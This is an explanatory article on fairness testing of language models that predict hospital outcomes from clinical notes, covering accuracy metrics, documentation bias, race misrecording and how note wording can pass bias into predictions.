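# Fairness testing of language models that predict patient outcomes from clinical notes

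## What does a language model that predicts patient outcomes do, and how is its accuracy measured?

Fairness testing of a clinical prediction model checks whether the model works as well for one group of patients as for another. Hospitals have long used models that make predictions from numbers such as age, blood pressure and laboratory results. A newer kind uses a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text, to estimate from doctors' and nurses' notes what will happen to a patient. Clinicians write about some groups of patients differently than others, so these models need their own fairness tests.

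A language model that predicts patient outcomes uses data from the electronic health record, the digital file that a hospital keeps on each patient. Some of this data is structured, with separate fields for diagnosis codes, vital signs, laboratory results and demographic details. The rest is free text and images, which *Natural Language Processing of Clinical Notes for Cancer Research and Patient Care* puts at about 80% of the data. Clinical notes are the free text that clinicians write about a patient. A doctor writes one on admission, doctors and nurses add more during the stay, and a clinician writes a discharge summary when the patient leaves.

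In *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models*, Anderson, Shaikh and colleagues (2026) distinguish diagnostic models, which estimate whether a patient has a disease now, from prognostic models, which estimate the probability of a future outcome. For hospital patients, the usual outcomes are death during the stay, readmission within 30 days of discharge, and sudden deterioration. Each needs a label, the recorded outcome that developers train the model to predict and test it against. The label for the same outcome can differ between studies. In *Health system-scale language models are all-purpose prediction engines*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2023) counted a patient as readmitted if the record held a new admission note within 30 days. In *ClinicRealm*, Zhu, Gao and colleagues (2026) also counted patients who died within those 30 days. No single agreed event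 defines deterioration, so developers choose a stand-in such as an unplanned transfer to intensive care.

### Three ways to get from a note to a risk

Developers first train a language model to fill in words hidden from a large collection of clinical notes, which teaches it how such notes are written. They then fine-tune it, which means training it further on past notes labeled with each patient's outcome, until its output, a number between 0 and 1, is generally higher for patients who had the outcome. *ClinicalBERT* (2019) used this method to predict 30-day readmission, with intensive-care notes from one Boston hospital.

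Jiang, Liu and their co-workers built NYUTron at NYU Langone Health, a health system in New York. They pretrained it on 7.25 million notes from 387,144 patients and fine-tuned it for five tasks, including predicting death in hospital and readmission. They reported accuracy as AUC, a score that runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for a perfect ranking of patients by risk. On readmission, NYUTron reached 0.80, about 0.05 higher than a model that used four structured items such as length of stay and recent emergency visits. NYUTron processes only the first 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) of a note. This limit matters for testing because the discharge notes in its readmission data averaged about 960 words, so close to half of a typical note, or more, never reached the model.

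*Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes Lang1, a family of larger models from the same group, pretrained on 80 billion tokens of clinical text mixed with web text. After fine-tuning, the version with a billion parameters averaged an AUC of 0.85 across the five tasks. The paper's most useful finding for fairness is that Lang1's predictions stayed close to chance throughout pretraining and improved only with training on labelled outcomes. Such a model therefore learns to predict who will return to hospital largely from one institution's readmission records.

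A hospital can also skip the training, send the note to a general-purpose model with an instruction, called a prompt, and use the reply as the prediction. Shah-Mohammadi, Millar and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding uncertainty in large language model predictions of early death*, tried this with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on the first 24 hours of notes about intensive-care patients with acute kidney failure. The prompt told the model to look for vital signs, symptoms, laboratory results and other findings, and to answer "Yes" for a high risk of death in hospital and "No" otherwise. GPT-4o answered "Yes" for 93% of the patients who died and 87% of those who survived. The test sample had about as many deaths as survivals, but only 19.3% of patients in the full cohort died. At that rate, a "Yes" would have been right about 20% of the time, hardly more often than if the model had answered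 "Yes" for every patient.

Newer models do much better, though estimates differ on how much. Zhu and colleagues gave prompted models the first 24 hours of notes from a Boston hospital. DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model, predicted death with an AUC of 0.91, against 0.88 for the best fine-tuned model in the comparison. In the Lang1 study, a prompted model from the same family reached 0.94 on death but between 0.60 and 0.71 on the other four tasks. The two studies therefore have similar results for death but not for readmission, where Zhu and colleagues report AUCs as high as 0.88 for prompted models. Part of that gap probably comes from the labels. Their readmission label includes deaths after discharge, which a discharge summary may well give signs of, and it applied to about 24% of their training patients, against about 11% in New York.

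The timing of the note can inflate results even more. When Zhu and co-workers gave models the finished discharge summary, the AUC for death in hospital rose to 0.98. Clinicians write that summary after the outcome is known, and although the team removed words such as "deceased", they treat the task as document classification rather than prediction. Prompted models are also sensitive to the wording of the prompt. *Prompt-Sensitive Decision Behavior of Large Language Models*, a study of intensive-care patients with brain haemorrhage, found substantial variation between prompting strategies on identical structured data, and it cautions against treating the models' numbers as risk estimates without calibration.

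In the remaining design, a language model extracts facts from the notes and a statistical model uses them to estimate risk. Kiermeyer, Lenfers and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models enable prognostic stratification of cancer patients*, tested this design at University Hospital Essen in Germany on 2,708 patients with non-small-cell lung cancer and 814 with colon cancer. They ran Llama 4 Scout, an open-weight model from Meta, on the hospital's own computers and gave it notes and discharge reports from before treatment. For each patient, the model returned the sites to which the cancer had spread, diagnosis codes for other illnesses, seven yes-or-no indicators such as pain and impaired mobility, and scores from 0 to 100 for physical condition and likelihood of survival. The team entered these results, along with age, sex and tumour stage, into a random survival forest, a method that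 combines many decision trees to estimate the risk of death over time.

Accuracy was measured with the C-index, the counterpart of AUC for survival times. Tumour stage alone scored 0.64 for lung cancer and 0.59 for colon cancer. With the facts extracted from the notes, the scores rose to 0.72 and 0.70. The colon cancer increase somewhat overstates what the notes add, since stage, age and sex together already scored 0.66.

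A variant of the model replaced the facts with an embedding, a list of numbers that encodes a text as a whole, and did slightly worse (0.69 and 0.68). A simple regression on the embedding recovered the sex of lung patients with a balanced accuracy of 0.76, where 0.5 is chance. Text can thus act as a proxy, standing in for information that nobody entered as a variable.

Extracted facts are easier to inspect. The Essen team hand-checked a sample of illnesses that Llama had reported but the structured record lacked. They confirmed 266 of 269 in the lung group and 242 of 251 in the colon group. The name of an extracted item can still be misleading. Lung patients whom Llama marked as "high-risk" died at 0.71 times the rate of other lung patients, after adjustment for stage and the other variables. Kiermeyer and colleagues also compared accuracy by age, sex, stage, tumour type and document source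 and found it stable. They did not compare it by ethnicity, language or insurance, and all the patients came from one hospital.

### What the accuracy figures mean

Most of these systems produce a risk score, which is the predicted probability of the outcome. Suppose a hospital scores 1,000 patients at discharge and 100 of them return within 30 days. The base rate, the share of a group that has the outcome, is 10%. The hospital also sets a threshold and flags patients who score above it for action, perhaps a follow-up call. It flags 200 patients, and 70 of them return within 30 days.

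| | Readmitted | Not readmitted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 70 | 130 | 200 |
| Not flagged | 30 | 770 | 800 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the outcome whom the model flags, here 70 of the 100 who returned, or 70%. The false-positive rate is the share of patients without the outcome whom the model flags, here 130 of the 900 who did not return, or 14.4%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the outcome, here 70 of 200, or 35%.

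Lowering the threshold catches more readmissions but also flags more patients who will not be readmitted. For example, researchers ran NYUTron on 29,286 discharges between January and April 2022, and 3,271 (11.2%) of them ended in readmission. The researchers had set the threshold at a predicted risk of 7% because it kept sensitivity above 80% in earlier data. At that threshold, the model flagged 2,692 of the 3,271 readmissions, a sensitivity of 82.3%. Its positive predictive value was 20.6%. These figures imply that the model flagged about 13,000 discharges, nearly 45% of the total, with a false-positive rate of about 40%.

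The right risk threshold for flagging patients depends on what happens to them once they are flagged. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) argue in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* that the threshold should follow from the harm of each kind of error, and they object to targets such as "we need 90% sensitivity". In their account, a threshold of 10% means accepting up to nine false alarms for each true case. That may be sensible if flagged patients receive a phone call, but reckless if they receive an operation.

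Positive predictive value depends on the base rate as well as the threshold. If the sensitivity and false-positive rate stayed the same but only 2% of patients had the outcome, roughly the rate of death in hospital in the NYU data, 20 of every 1,000 patients would die. The model would flag 14 of them along with about 140 others. Its positive predictive value would drop from 35% to 9%, although it would sort patients just as well as before.

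AUC does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the outcome has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. What counts as a good AUC depends on the outcome. *Machine Learning Prediction of 90-Day Readmission and Mortality in General Internal Medicine* reports an AUC of about 0.82 for death and 0.645 for readmission, and cites reviews that usually find 0.60 to 0.70 for readmission. The study attributes the difficulty of predicting readmission to factors that the record does not capture. AUC depends only on the order of the scores. As Van Calster, Collins and their co-authors point out, dividing every predicted risk by 100 would leave the AUC unchanged, but patients in serious danger would fall below any sensible threshold.

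Calibration, which AUC does not measure, is the agreement between predicted risks and observed rates. Among patients with a predicted risk of 20%, for example, about 20% should have the outcome. In the worked example, 35% of the 200 flagged patients returned, so a calibrated model would have given them an average risk of about 35%. In *Calibration*, Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019) show the effect of poor calibration by comparing two British models of cardiovascular risk with almost identical AUCs, 0.771 and 0.776. At a threshold of 20% risk, the well-calibrated model selected 110 of every 1,000 men for treatment, while the other, which overestimated risk, selected 206.

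### How a good overall figure hides a poor one

All of these measures are averages over the patients in the test data, so large groups affect them most. If 100 of the 1,000 patients in the example speak little English, they form a subgroup, a set of patients who share a characteristic. Suppose ten of them are readmitted and the model flags three, while among the other 900 patients it flags 67 of the 90 who are readmitted. Sensitivity is then 30% in the small group, 74% in the large one, and 70% overall. If the model had served both groups equally well, overall sensitivity would have been about 74%, so a 44-point shortfall for one patient in ten lowers the overall figure by only four points. The subgroup figure is also uncertain, because three out of ten is compatible with a true sensitivity anywhere between about 7% and 65%.

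Real models show similar gaps, though usually smaller ones. *Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements*, a study of 30-day mortality in intensive care, reports an AUC of 0.897 overall, 0.955 for patients under 50, and 0.853 for patients aged 80 and over, who had the highest death rate of any age group (17.1%). Predicted and observed risks also differed by more than 0.02 among Black patients and among patients of other or unknown race, so the study flagged both groups for recalibration before use. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* describes a model of death in hospital among 143,049 patients in the Toronto area, which had an AUC of 0.86 for circulatory disease and 0.77 for cancers. Some of these differences in AUC may reflect the patients rather than a fault in the model, because it is harder to rank people by risk when nearly all of them are very ill. A lower AUC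 in one subgroup is a reason to look further, but does not by itself establish unfairness.

Comparing subgroups does not help if the label is wrong. *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models* describes a model, examined by Obermeyer and colleagues in 2019, that used health-care costs as a proxy for health needs. Black patients had historically had less access to care, so their costs understated how ill they were. The model performed well overall, and its bias was discovered only after deployment.

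Clinicians decide what to mention in a note, at what length and in which words, and those decisions can differ between groups of patients who are equally ill. Laboratory measurements carry error too, but they are less prone to this problem because an analyser reports potassium on the same scale for every patient. The length of a note alone may affect the prediction. In the kidney-failure study, the notes of patients whose deaths GPT-4o failed to predict averaged 461 tokens, against 1,376 for those whose deaths it predicted.

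## How do clinical notes differ between groups of patients?

Documentation bias is a systematic difference in how clinicians write about equally ill patients from different groups. A note may contain stigmatizing language, which is wording that doubts, blames or disparages the patient. It may also omit a symptom that the clinician would have recorded for someone else. A patient who has rarely seen a doctor may have a thin record overall. Clinicians also copy text from one note into the next, so a single judgment can appear many times. The race and ethnicity fields are often wrong, which makes comparisons between groups less reliable.

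### Doubt, blame and disparagement

Most of the research concerns wording. Some wording casts doubt on what the patient says. *Racial bias in clinician assessment of patient credibility* (Beach, Harrigian and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "she insisted she took her medication", where "she took her medication" would have been neutral. Other wording blames the patient for the illness or for failed treatment. *Examination of Stigmatizing Language in the Electronic Health Record* (Himmelstein, Bates and Zhou, 2022) quotes "noncompliant with insulin regimen" from a hospital note. Disparaging wording describes the patient with a negative label or trait, such as "belligerent" or "habitual cocaine user".

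Such words can reflect the writer's attitudes. *Physician Use of Stigmatizing Language in Patient Medical Records* cites a survey of 655 emergency physicians in which those who used the term "sickler" for people with sickle cell disease were more likely to have negative attitudes toward them. But researchers do not agree on a definition of stigmatizing language. In *Identifying stigmatizing language in clinical documentation*, Barcelona, Scharp and colleagues (2024) reviewed nine early studies and found that some teams derived their categories from reading notes, while others relied on interviews, expert panels or professional guidelines.

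### Why estimates run from under 1% of notes to 71%

Himmelstein and colleagues searched 48,651 admission notes, written at one academic medical center in 2018, for terms considered stigmatizing in published guidance on diabetes, substance use and chronic pain, and flagged 2.5% of the notes. Beach and colleagues looked only for wording that undermines a patient's credibility, such as "claims", "insists" or "poor historian", and found it in 0.82% of 13 million notes from a mid-Atlantic health system. Lee, Aysola and colleagues also looked for expressions of doubt and flagged 71% of 54,936 admission notes from three hospitals in the Northeast (*Race and Ethnicity and Clinician Linguistic Expressions of Doubt*, 2024).

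Nearly all of the difference between 0.82% and 71% comes from which words were counted. Lee's team counted "denies" and "reports", each of which appeared in about 42% of the notes. They reasoned that "the patient reports numbness" lets a clinician stay noncommittal, while "the patient had numbness" does not. But clinicians also use these verbs out of habit, without intending doubt. Beach's team had counted similar constructions in earlier work and dropped them for that reason. "Claims", which is on both lists, appeared in only 0.27% of the notes Lee's team studied.

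Reported rates of stigmatizing language also depend on whether a study counts notes or patients. *Stigmatizing and Positive Language in Birth Clinical Notes* (Hulchafo, Scroggins and colleagues, 2025) counted patients. Of the 18,646 people in the study, who gave birth at two hospitals, 49.3% had at least one stigmatizing phrase in their notes. Each patient had about 11 notes, so there were many chances to find such a phrase. The categories were also broad, and an instruction never to sleep in bed with the infant, because of the risk of suffocation, counted as authoritarian language. Wording that questioned credibility appeared in the notes of only 16 patients.

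Software that detects stigmatizing language introduces errors. The oldest method flags every match to a word list regardless of context, so a list that contains "junky" also flags a "junky" cough. The list that Himmelstein's team published includes "failure", which appeared about 25,900 times in their notes and is also part of neutral terms such as "heart failure". Only 1,197 notes counted as stigmatizing, so the rule behind the 2.5% figure must have been narrower than the list.

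A classifier uses context to judge whether a word such as "insists" expresses doubt. Beach's team had people label 2,337 excerpts that contained credibility-related terms, then trained a version of ClinicalBERT on them. In their scheme, "he insists he has stopped drinking" expresses doubt, while "he insists on being seen by a cardiologist" does not. The models had F1 scores between 0.70 and 0.89. F1 is a common measure of a classifier's accuracy that ranges from 0 to 1 and combines the share of flagged texts that deserve the flag with the share of deserving texts that are flagged.

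Large language models can detect stigmatizing language better than keyword searches, at least on familiar notes. In *Detecting stigmatizing language in clinical notes with large language models*, Sethi, Caskey and colleagues (2026) tested a keyword search and a fine-tuned Llama 3 model on finding stigmatizing language about addiction in intensive-care notes. The keyword search scored 0.68 and the model scored 0.97. However, half of those test notes contained stigmatizing language, a far higher share than in practice. On 288,130 notes from Wisconsin, where the share was 0.72%, the model's score fell to 0.76 and the keyword search scored 0.70.

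Detectors of biased language also perform worse when they move between specialties and hospitals. In *Fine-Tune, Don't Prompt, Your Language Model to Identify Biased Language*, Landi, Alleva and colleagues (2026) trained a model on delivery notes from a New York hospital system. It scored 0.96 on notes from that system but below 0.70 on discharge notes from a Boston hospital. They attribute the drop partly to words that have a plain clinical meaning in one specialty and a judgmental one in another.

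Models prompted to detect stigmatizing language can flag too many notes or too few. In a 2026 study by Teenu Xavier and colleagues, summarized by George Mason University, the largest model tested correctly labeled 94% of stigmatizing notes but only 47% of neutral ones, while the smallest correctly labeled 2% of stigmatizing notes and 99.7% of neutral ones. If 100 of a hospital's 10,000 notes contained stigmatizing language, a prevalence of 1%, the largest model would flag about 5,340 notes (53%) and the smallest about 32 (0.3%).

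Figures for how common stigmatizing language is in clinical notes are hard to interpret without knowing how it was measured. Comparisons between groups within one study are safer, but they assume that the detector makes the same errors for everyone. *Stigmatizing Language in Gender-Expansive Patient Records* (Xue, Chayko and Singh, 2026) tested that assumption on notes about gender-expansive patients, a term that covers transgender, nonbinary and other people whose gender falls outside or extends beyond the male/female binary. The best detector's false-positive rate differed by almost 16 percentage points between those patients and others. Using a separate threshold for each group reduced the difference to under 7 points. Such a difference in errors can create a false disparity between groups or hide a real one. The paper's comparison of the two groups avoids this problem because people labeled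 the notes.

### Whose notes contain more of it

Most studies report group differences as odds ratios. The odds of something are the share of patients who have it divided by the share who do not. In the birth study, 54.9% of Black patients and 46.7% of White patients had stigmatizing language in their notes. The odds are therefore 1.22 for Black patients and 0.88 for White patients, and the odds ratio is 1.39. Researchers then adjust the ratio for characteristics such as age and insurance.

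The table also includes *Identifying Patterns of Stigmatizing Language Use in the Safety Net*, for which Gogia, Li and colleagues (2026) searched 15 million notes from New York City's public hospital system for nine disparaging terms, including "combative", "hysterical" and "difficult patient".

| Study | Share with stigmatizing language | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Himmelstein and colleagues | 2.5% of all notes | Black patients 0.67 percentage points above White patients |
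| Beach and colleagues | 1.09% of notes about Black patients, 0.72% about White patients | Odds ratio 1.29 |
| Lee and colleagues | 71.0% of all notes | Odds ratio 1.21, Black against White |
| Hulchafo and colleagues | 54.9% of Black patients, 46.7% of White patients | Odds ratio 1.16 |
| Xue and colleagues | 62.3% of notes about gender-expansive patients, 25.5% of others | Odds ratio 4.87 |
| Gogia and colleagues | 4.7% of White, 4.1% of Black and 2.1% of Hispanic patients | Odds ratios 1.5 for White and 1.2 for Black patients |

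An odds ratio can make a small difference look large when the wording is rare. In Beach's notes, a ratio of 1.29 amounts to about two extra notes per thousand. A similar ratio in Lee's data would mean several extra notes per hundred, though mostly because of words like "reports". In the birth study, the ratio fell from 1.39 to 1.22 after adjustment for age, marital status, insurance and language, and to 1.16 after further adjustment for details of the birth. The largest racial gap is in an earlier study included in Barcelona and colleagues' review. In its 40,113 notes from a Chicago medical center, Black patients had 2.54 times the adjusted odds of a negative description.

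Gender-expansive patients show the widest gap in the table. Part of the gap comes from misgendering, meaning pronouns or gendered terms that conflict with the identity stated in the same note. Without misgendering, the share was 41.8%, still well above the 25.5% in the comparison group, and the adjusted odds ratio was 2.12. However, the sample is skewed because Xue's team found these patients by searching for words such as "transgender", so the 366 notes come from cases where a clinician had written about gender identity. The team adjusted for race, age and language but not for diagnoses.

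Several results show the opposite pattern. In New York's public hospitals, White patients had the highest rate, and it stayed elevated after adjustment for homelessness, substance use and other factors. White patients who rely on public hospitals may differ from White patients at an academic center in ways that no adjustment captures. The nine terms all describe behavior, so they would also miss the doubt that Beach's team measured.

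Beach's own results are also mixed. Notes about Black patients were less likely than others to mention drug-seeking, although every other kind of doubt in the study was more common. Compared with White patients, Asian patients had lower odds of wording that undermines credibility (odds ratio 0.85) and higher odds of wording that supports it, such as "good historian" (1.30). Hispanic patients had the same overall odds of undermining wording as White patients, but clinicians were less likely to question their honesty and more likely to call them poor historians.

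In the birth study, Black patients' notes contained more stigmatizing language and also more positive language, such as phrases that describe a patient's preferences. Both differences would appear if more was written about each Black patient. When Hulchafo's team split patients into halves by length of stay, the odds of stigmatizing language were still about 15% to 20% higher for Black patients in each half, but with full adjustment neither estimate was clearly distinguishable from no difference.

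### How much reflects health or the place of care?

Patients in different groups see different clinicians in different places. In Beach's data, emergency departments produced 17.6% of the notes about Black patients and 9.5% of those about White patients, and trainees wrote 21% and 14% respectively. Wording varies with both the setting and the clinician. In New York, disparaging terms appeared in about 1% of inpatient and emergency notes but 0.1% of outpatient notes, and social workers, counselors and psychologists used them most. A group that gets more of its care in emergency departments will have more of this language in its notes even if every clinician treats all patients alike.

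Groups also differ in health, and some terms on the lists are close to diagnoses. The phrases that Sethi's team flagged most often were "alcohol abuse" and "etoh abuse" ("etoh" is shorthand for alcohol). How often they appear depends heavily on how many patients in a group have a drinking problem.

Adjustment deals with part of this. The odds ratio between Black and White patients in Beach's study was 1.55 before adjustment and 1.46 after accounting for age, gender, insurance and interpreter use. It fell to 1.29 once the model also included substance use disorder, severe mental illness, department and type of clinician. The remaining 1.29 may still include differences in illness that the diagnosis codes miss. It may also be too low, because clinicians decide who receives a diagnosis of substance use disorder. If they give it more readily to Black patients, adjusting for it removes some of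 the bias under study. AJMC (2025) lists further limits: the study covers one health system and a small set of terms, leaves out nurses' notes, and does not account for the clinicians' own age, sex or race.

*Deadly Stigma* (Singh, 2026) tries to separate the effect of wording from that of health by comparing patients on either side of a body mass index of 30, the arbitrary cutoff at which hospital records label patients obese. Patients at 29.9 and 30.1 are about equally healthy, yet those just above the cutoff received less diagnostic effort and died at a higher rate. The rise in deaths came from the patients of the quarter of clinicians who used stigmatizing language most. Mortality among those patients rose by about 1.3 percentage points at the cutoff, in a population where roughly 1% died in hospital. An effect that large from a label needs replication. The evidence on wording is weaker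 than the evidence on deaths. Stigmatizing language in those clinicians' notes rose by about 4 points at the cutoff, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out chance. The increase was clearer relative to their colleagues' notes, where such language fell.

### What the notes leave out

Omissions are harder to study than words because searching the notes cannot reveal what clinicians left out. An experiment can detect omissions because the researchers know what the clinician saw. Fairfax and Wilder (2026), in *Race and gender disparities in mental health documentation in primary care*, had 111 practicing clinicians in the United States write a note after watching a video of a patient whose apparent race and gender varied. For Black patients, the clinicians recorded fewer mental health concerns and fewer requests or recommendations for follow-up care. They rated White patients' mental health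 as significantly worse. Differences in site of care cannot explain these results. The experiment does not show how large the gap is in ordinary practice, where clinicians know their patients and have less time to write.

Missing text is often more ambiguous than a missing laboratory value. A note may not mention depression because the patient is not depressed, because nobody asked, or because the clinician did not record the patient's answer.

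Some records are short because the patient has had few visits. Beach's counts average 9.7 notes per Black patient, 8.4 per White patient, 6.9 per Asian patient and 6.4 per Hispanic patient. Age accounts for some of the difference, since the average patient age across notes was 40 for Hispanic patients and 57 for White patients. Language may matter too. About 41% of the notes about Hispanic patients were for someone who used an interpreter, and conversations through an interpreter may lead to less detailed notes.

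### When the record has the wrong race

Every comparison so far depends on the race and ethnicity in the patient's record, which either the patient or a clerk may have entered. In *Error Rates in Race and Ethnicity Designation Across Large Pediatric Health Systems*, Freed, Bogan and colleagues (2024) asked parents for the race and ethnicity of 4,333 children and compared their answers with the records. Race matched exactly for 78% of children in the best of three health systems and for 41% in the worst. In *Assessing the accuracy of electronic health record gender identity and REaL data*, a survey of 117 patients at an academic medical center, 13% gave a race that differed from the one on file.

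Errors in recorded race affect some groups more than others. *Knowledge Architecture for Race and Ethnic Group Defining in Learning Health Systems* cites a comparison with patients' own reports in which records correctly identified 70.9% of Black patients and 98.8% of patients who were not Black. Suppose 300 of 1,000 patients are Black, and some other error affects 20% of Black patients and 10% of the rest. If the records were as accurate as in that comparison, they would place 87 Black patients in the other group. The measured error rates would then be 19.6% and 11.1%, reducing the apparent gap from 10 points to 8.5.

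That calculation assumes that misrecorded patients resemble the rest of their group. If they don't, the distortion can go in either direction. *Race and Ethnicity Misclassification in Hospital Discharge Data* examined severe complications of childbirth in Florida. Statewide, errors in recorded race and ethnicity made little difference except for American Indian and Alaska Native patients, whose complication rate looked higher than it was. Within individual hospitals, the errors made the rates of several groups look too low, especially for Hispanic patients. An audit of one hospital's model would have the same problem.

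Many race and ethnicity entries are blank. In the birth study, 45% of patients had no recorded race or ethnicity, so Hulchafo's team estimated it from names and census blocks. The method had performed well in the team's earlier tests, but the study relied on probable race or ethnicity for almost half of the sample.

### Copied text and its readers

Clinicians reuse a lot of text in their notes. In *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record*, Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia (2022) analyzed all 104 million notes written at Penn Medicine, a Pennsylvania health system, from 2015 to 2020. They counted a passage as duplicated if a run of ten words had already appeared in the same patient's record. By this measure, 50.1% of all text was duplicated, and the share rose from 33% in 2015 to 54% in 2020. The method misses paraphrases and may count some shared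 templates as copying.

Steinkamp's team found that 45.9% of the duplicated text came from a different author. A phrase such as "poor historian" can therefore appear in the notes of clinicians who never formed that opinion, and a study that counts notes containing the phrase will count every copy. The team broke down duplication by type of note and author rather than by patient group. They found more of it in longer records, where it approached 60%, so patients whom clinicians see often are the most exposed to copied text.

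Experiments show that a note's wording affects the next reader. Himmelstein and colleagues describe one that randomized 413 medical students and residents to read one of two notes about a patient with sickle cell disease. Both notes gave the same medical facts, but one used stigmatizing language. Attitudes toward the patient, on a scale from 7 to 35, averaged 20.3 among those who read the stigmatizing note and 25.1 among the others. Residents who read the stigmatizing note also chose less aggressive pain treatment, averaging 4.7 on a scale from 2 to 7, compared with 5.3 for the other residents. The two notes differed in about 20 places, so an ordinary note with one loaded phrase probably has a smaller effect.

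A later trial, reported in *Effects of Stigmatizing Language on Trainees' Clinical Decision-Making in Substance Use Disorders* (Sheth, Wilson and colleagues, 2025), found a weaker effect. It randomly assigned 366 medical students to read a stigmatizing or a neutral account of a patient in opioid withdrawal. Students who read the stigmatizing version chose less effective treatment, but the wording explained only about 1.3% of the variation in their choices. HealthDay's *Biased Language in Patient Handoffs Impedes Accurate Transfer of Clinical Information* (2025) reports on a study of spoken language, in which 169 trainees listened to simulated handoffs, where one clinician briefs the next. Those who heard wording that blamed the patient recalled the clinical information less accurately.

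In all three experiments, doctors in training read about invented patients. The experiments show that wording can change a reader's judgment when the facts stay the same, but not how often it changes the care of real patients, whom clinicians can also examine and question.

### AI drafts and the clinicians who edit them

Many notes now begin as drafts from ambient documentation tools, which record the conversation between patient and clinician and turn it into text for the clinician to edit and sign. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Stigmatizing Language in Clinical Documentation*, compared 66,297 sections of such drafts with the final versions in outpatient clinics at the University of California, Irvine. They searched both for 251 terms linked to stigmatizing language. At least one appeared in 21.4% of the draft sections and 24.0% of the final ones. In 6.1% of sections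 only the final version contained a listed term, and in 3.6% only the draft did.

The absolute rates are not very informative, because two words with everyday clinical uses, "control" and "believes", made up more than half of the matches in the drafts. Clinicians' edits to the drafts are more informative. Clinicians added 7,253 terms and removed 4,014. They most often added "states" (1,176 times) and "apparently" (853), both of which distance the writer from what the patient said. They also added more explicit judgments, such as "unreliable", "adamant" and "poor historian", but each only 11 to 13 times. Zhou's team compared versions of a note rather than groups of patients, so it is still unknown whether clinicians add more doubt to some patients' drafts than to others'.

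## How does a difference in the notes become a difference in predictions?

A prognostic model learns patterns that link past notes to recorded outcomes, including some that reflect how clinicians write rather than how ill their patients are. Documentation bias can reach the predictions in four ways. The text can act as a proxy for the patient's group. The label can be wrong more often for one group than for another. One group's notes can contain less usable information. Care can affect the outcome that the model predicts, so that past bias, or the model's own output, becomes part of the data. One model can have all four problems, and more data would fix only some of them.

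### Notes that reveal a patient's race

Leaving race out of a model's inputs does little good if the model can infer it from the text. In *Write It Like You See It*, Adam, Yang and colleagues (2022) tested whether models could predict race from nursing notes about 28,032 patients at a Boston hospital and 29,807 at a New York one, all of whom had reported their race as Black or White. They deleted explicit terms such as "African-American" and "Caucasian", and in the New York notes they also deleted the names of neighborhoods and hospitals that could indicate race. Then they trained models on the remaining text. The best one combined two methods that count words and ignore their order. Its AUC was 0.83 in Boston and 0.78 in New York, and it stayed above 0.7 for every diagnosis and hospital unit that the team checked.

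Some of the words associated with a patient's race reflect real differences in illness. "Sickle", "asthma" and "htn" (hypertension) pointed to Black patients. Others reflect religion or origin, such as "baptist", "kosher" and "russian". "Reddened", "pale" and "bruising" pointed to White patients, which is harder to explain because nurses should look for these signs in everyone. The team suspects that nurses may miss skin damage on darker skin, but this can't be confirmed from the notes alone. Among married women in Boston, the notes mentioned a husband for 64% of White patients and 50% of Black patients. In New York, "demanding" appeared in the notes of 1.2% of Black patients and 0.5% of White patients.

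Deleting the 25 most predictive words for each race from the Boston notes lowered the AUC only to 0.73, so the signal does not depend on a short list of words that a hospital could redact.

Adam's team also asked 42 physicians to judge race from ten redacted notes each. The physicians were right 54% of the time and called about three-quarters of their answers complete guesses. The team concludes that clinicians would probably not notice if a model were relying on race. But the survey is weaker evidence than it appears that the model can infer race better than physicians can. The team chose ten notes on which the model had been right about four, wrong about four and unsure about two, so the model would also have scored around 50% on them. The model's AUC of 0.83 also came from pooling all of a patient's notes.

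A model's ability to infer race causes harm only when race is related to what the model learns to predict. Adam's team simulated such a case. They took the Boston notes of 2,014 Black and 2,014 White adults and randomly gave half of the patients an invented condition that called for treatment, such as acute pain. They then assigned the treatment to eligible Black patients less often than to eligible White patients and trained a simple regression on the redacted notes plus the condition. When the treatment gap in the training data was 30 percentage points, the model recommended treatment for Black patients nearly 10 points less often than for White patients. A 10-point gap in the training data led to a gap of about 3 points in the recommendations.

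A rough calculation shows why about a third of the gap appears in the predictions. Suppose clinicians treated 80% of eligible White patients and 50% of eligible Black patients, and the two groups were the same size. A model given each patient's race would predict those two rates, and a model with no information about race would predict 65% for everyone. Now suppose that, from the text, the model estimates an average probability of being Black of 67% for Black patients and 33% for White patients. Its predictions would then average 60% for Black patients and 70% for White patients, a gap of 10 points instead of 30. A model that infers race more accurately would reproduce more of the gap.

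The simulation combined real notes with simulated treatment decisions that depended only on eligibility and race. In actual records, severity of illness also affects treatment, and a model may rely on it more than on race. The simulation therefore shows that bias can pass through redacted notes, but not how much would do so in a model used in a hospital.

Newer studies of language models find the same kind of signal, though its strength varies. In *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) gave discharge summaries, only 4.3% of which mentioned race, to two sizes of Google's open-weight model Gemma 2. With a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into thousands of features, they found a single feature that distinguished Black from White patients with an AUC of 0.63 in the smaller model and 0.72 in the larger.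 The feature responded to "African American" and to conditions that are more common among Black patients, as well as to cocaine use, gunshot wounds and incarceration.

Ahsan and Wallace then tested whether this feature affects what the models write. They asked the models whether each of 500 hospitalized patients was at risk of becoming belligerent, and artificially strengthened the feature while the models answered. The share of "Yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger. Strengthening the equivalent feature for White patients changed the share by −1 and 9 points, respectively. None of the models' written reasoning mentioned race, so a clinician could not have detected its influence by reading the explanations. But the intervention was strong enough that the models usually went on to state that the patient was Black. The experiment shows that race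 can drive such a judgment, but provides little evidence of how often it does without intervention.

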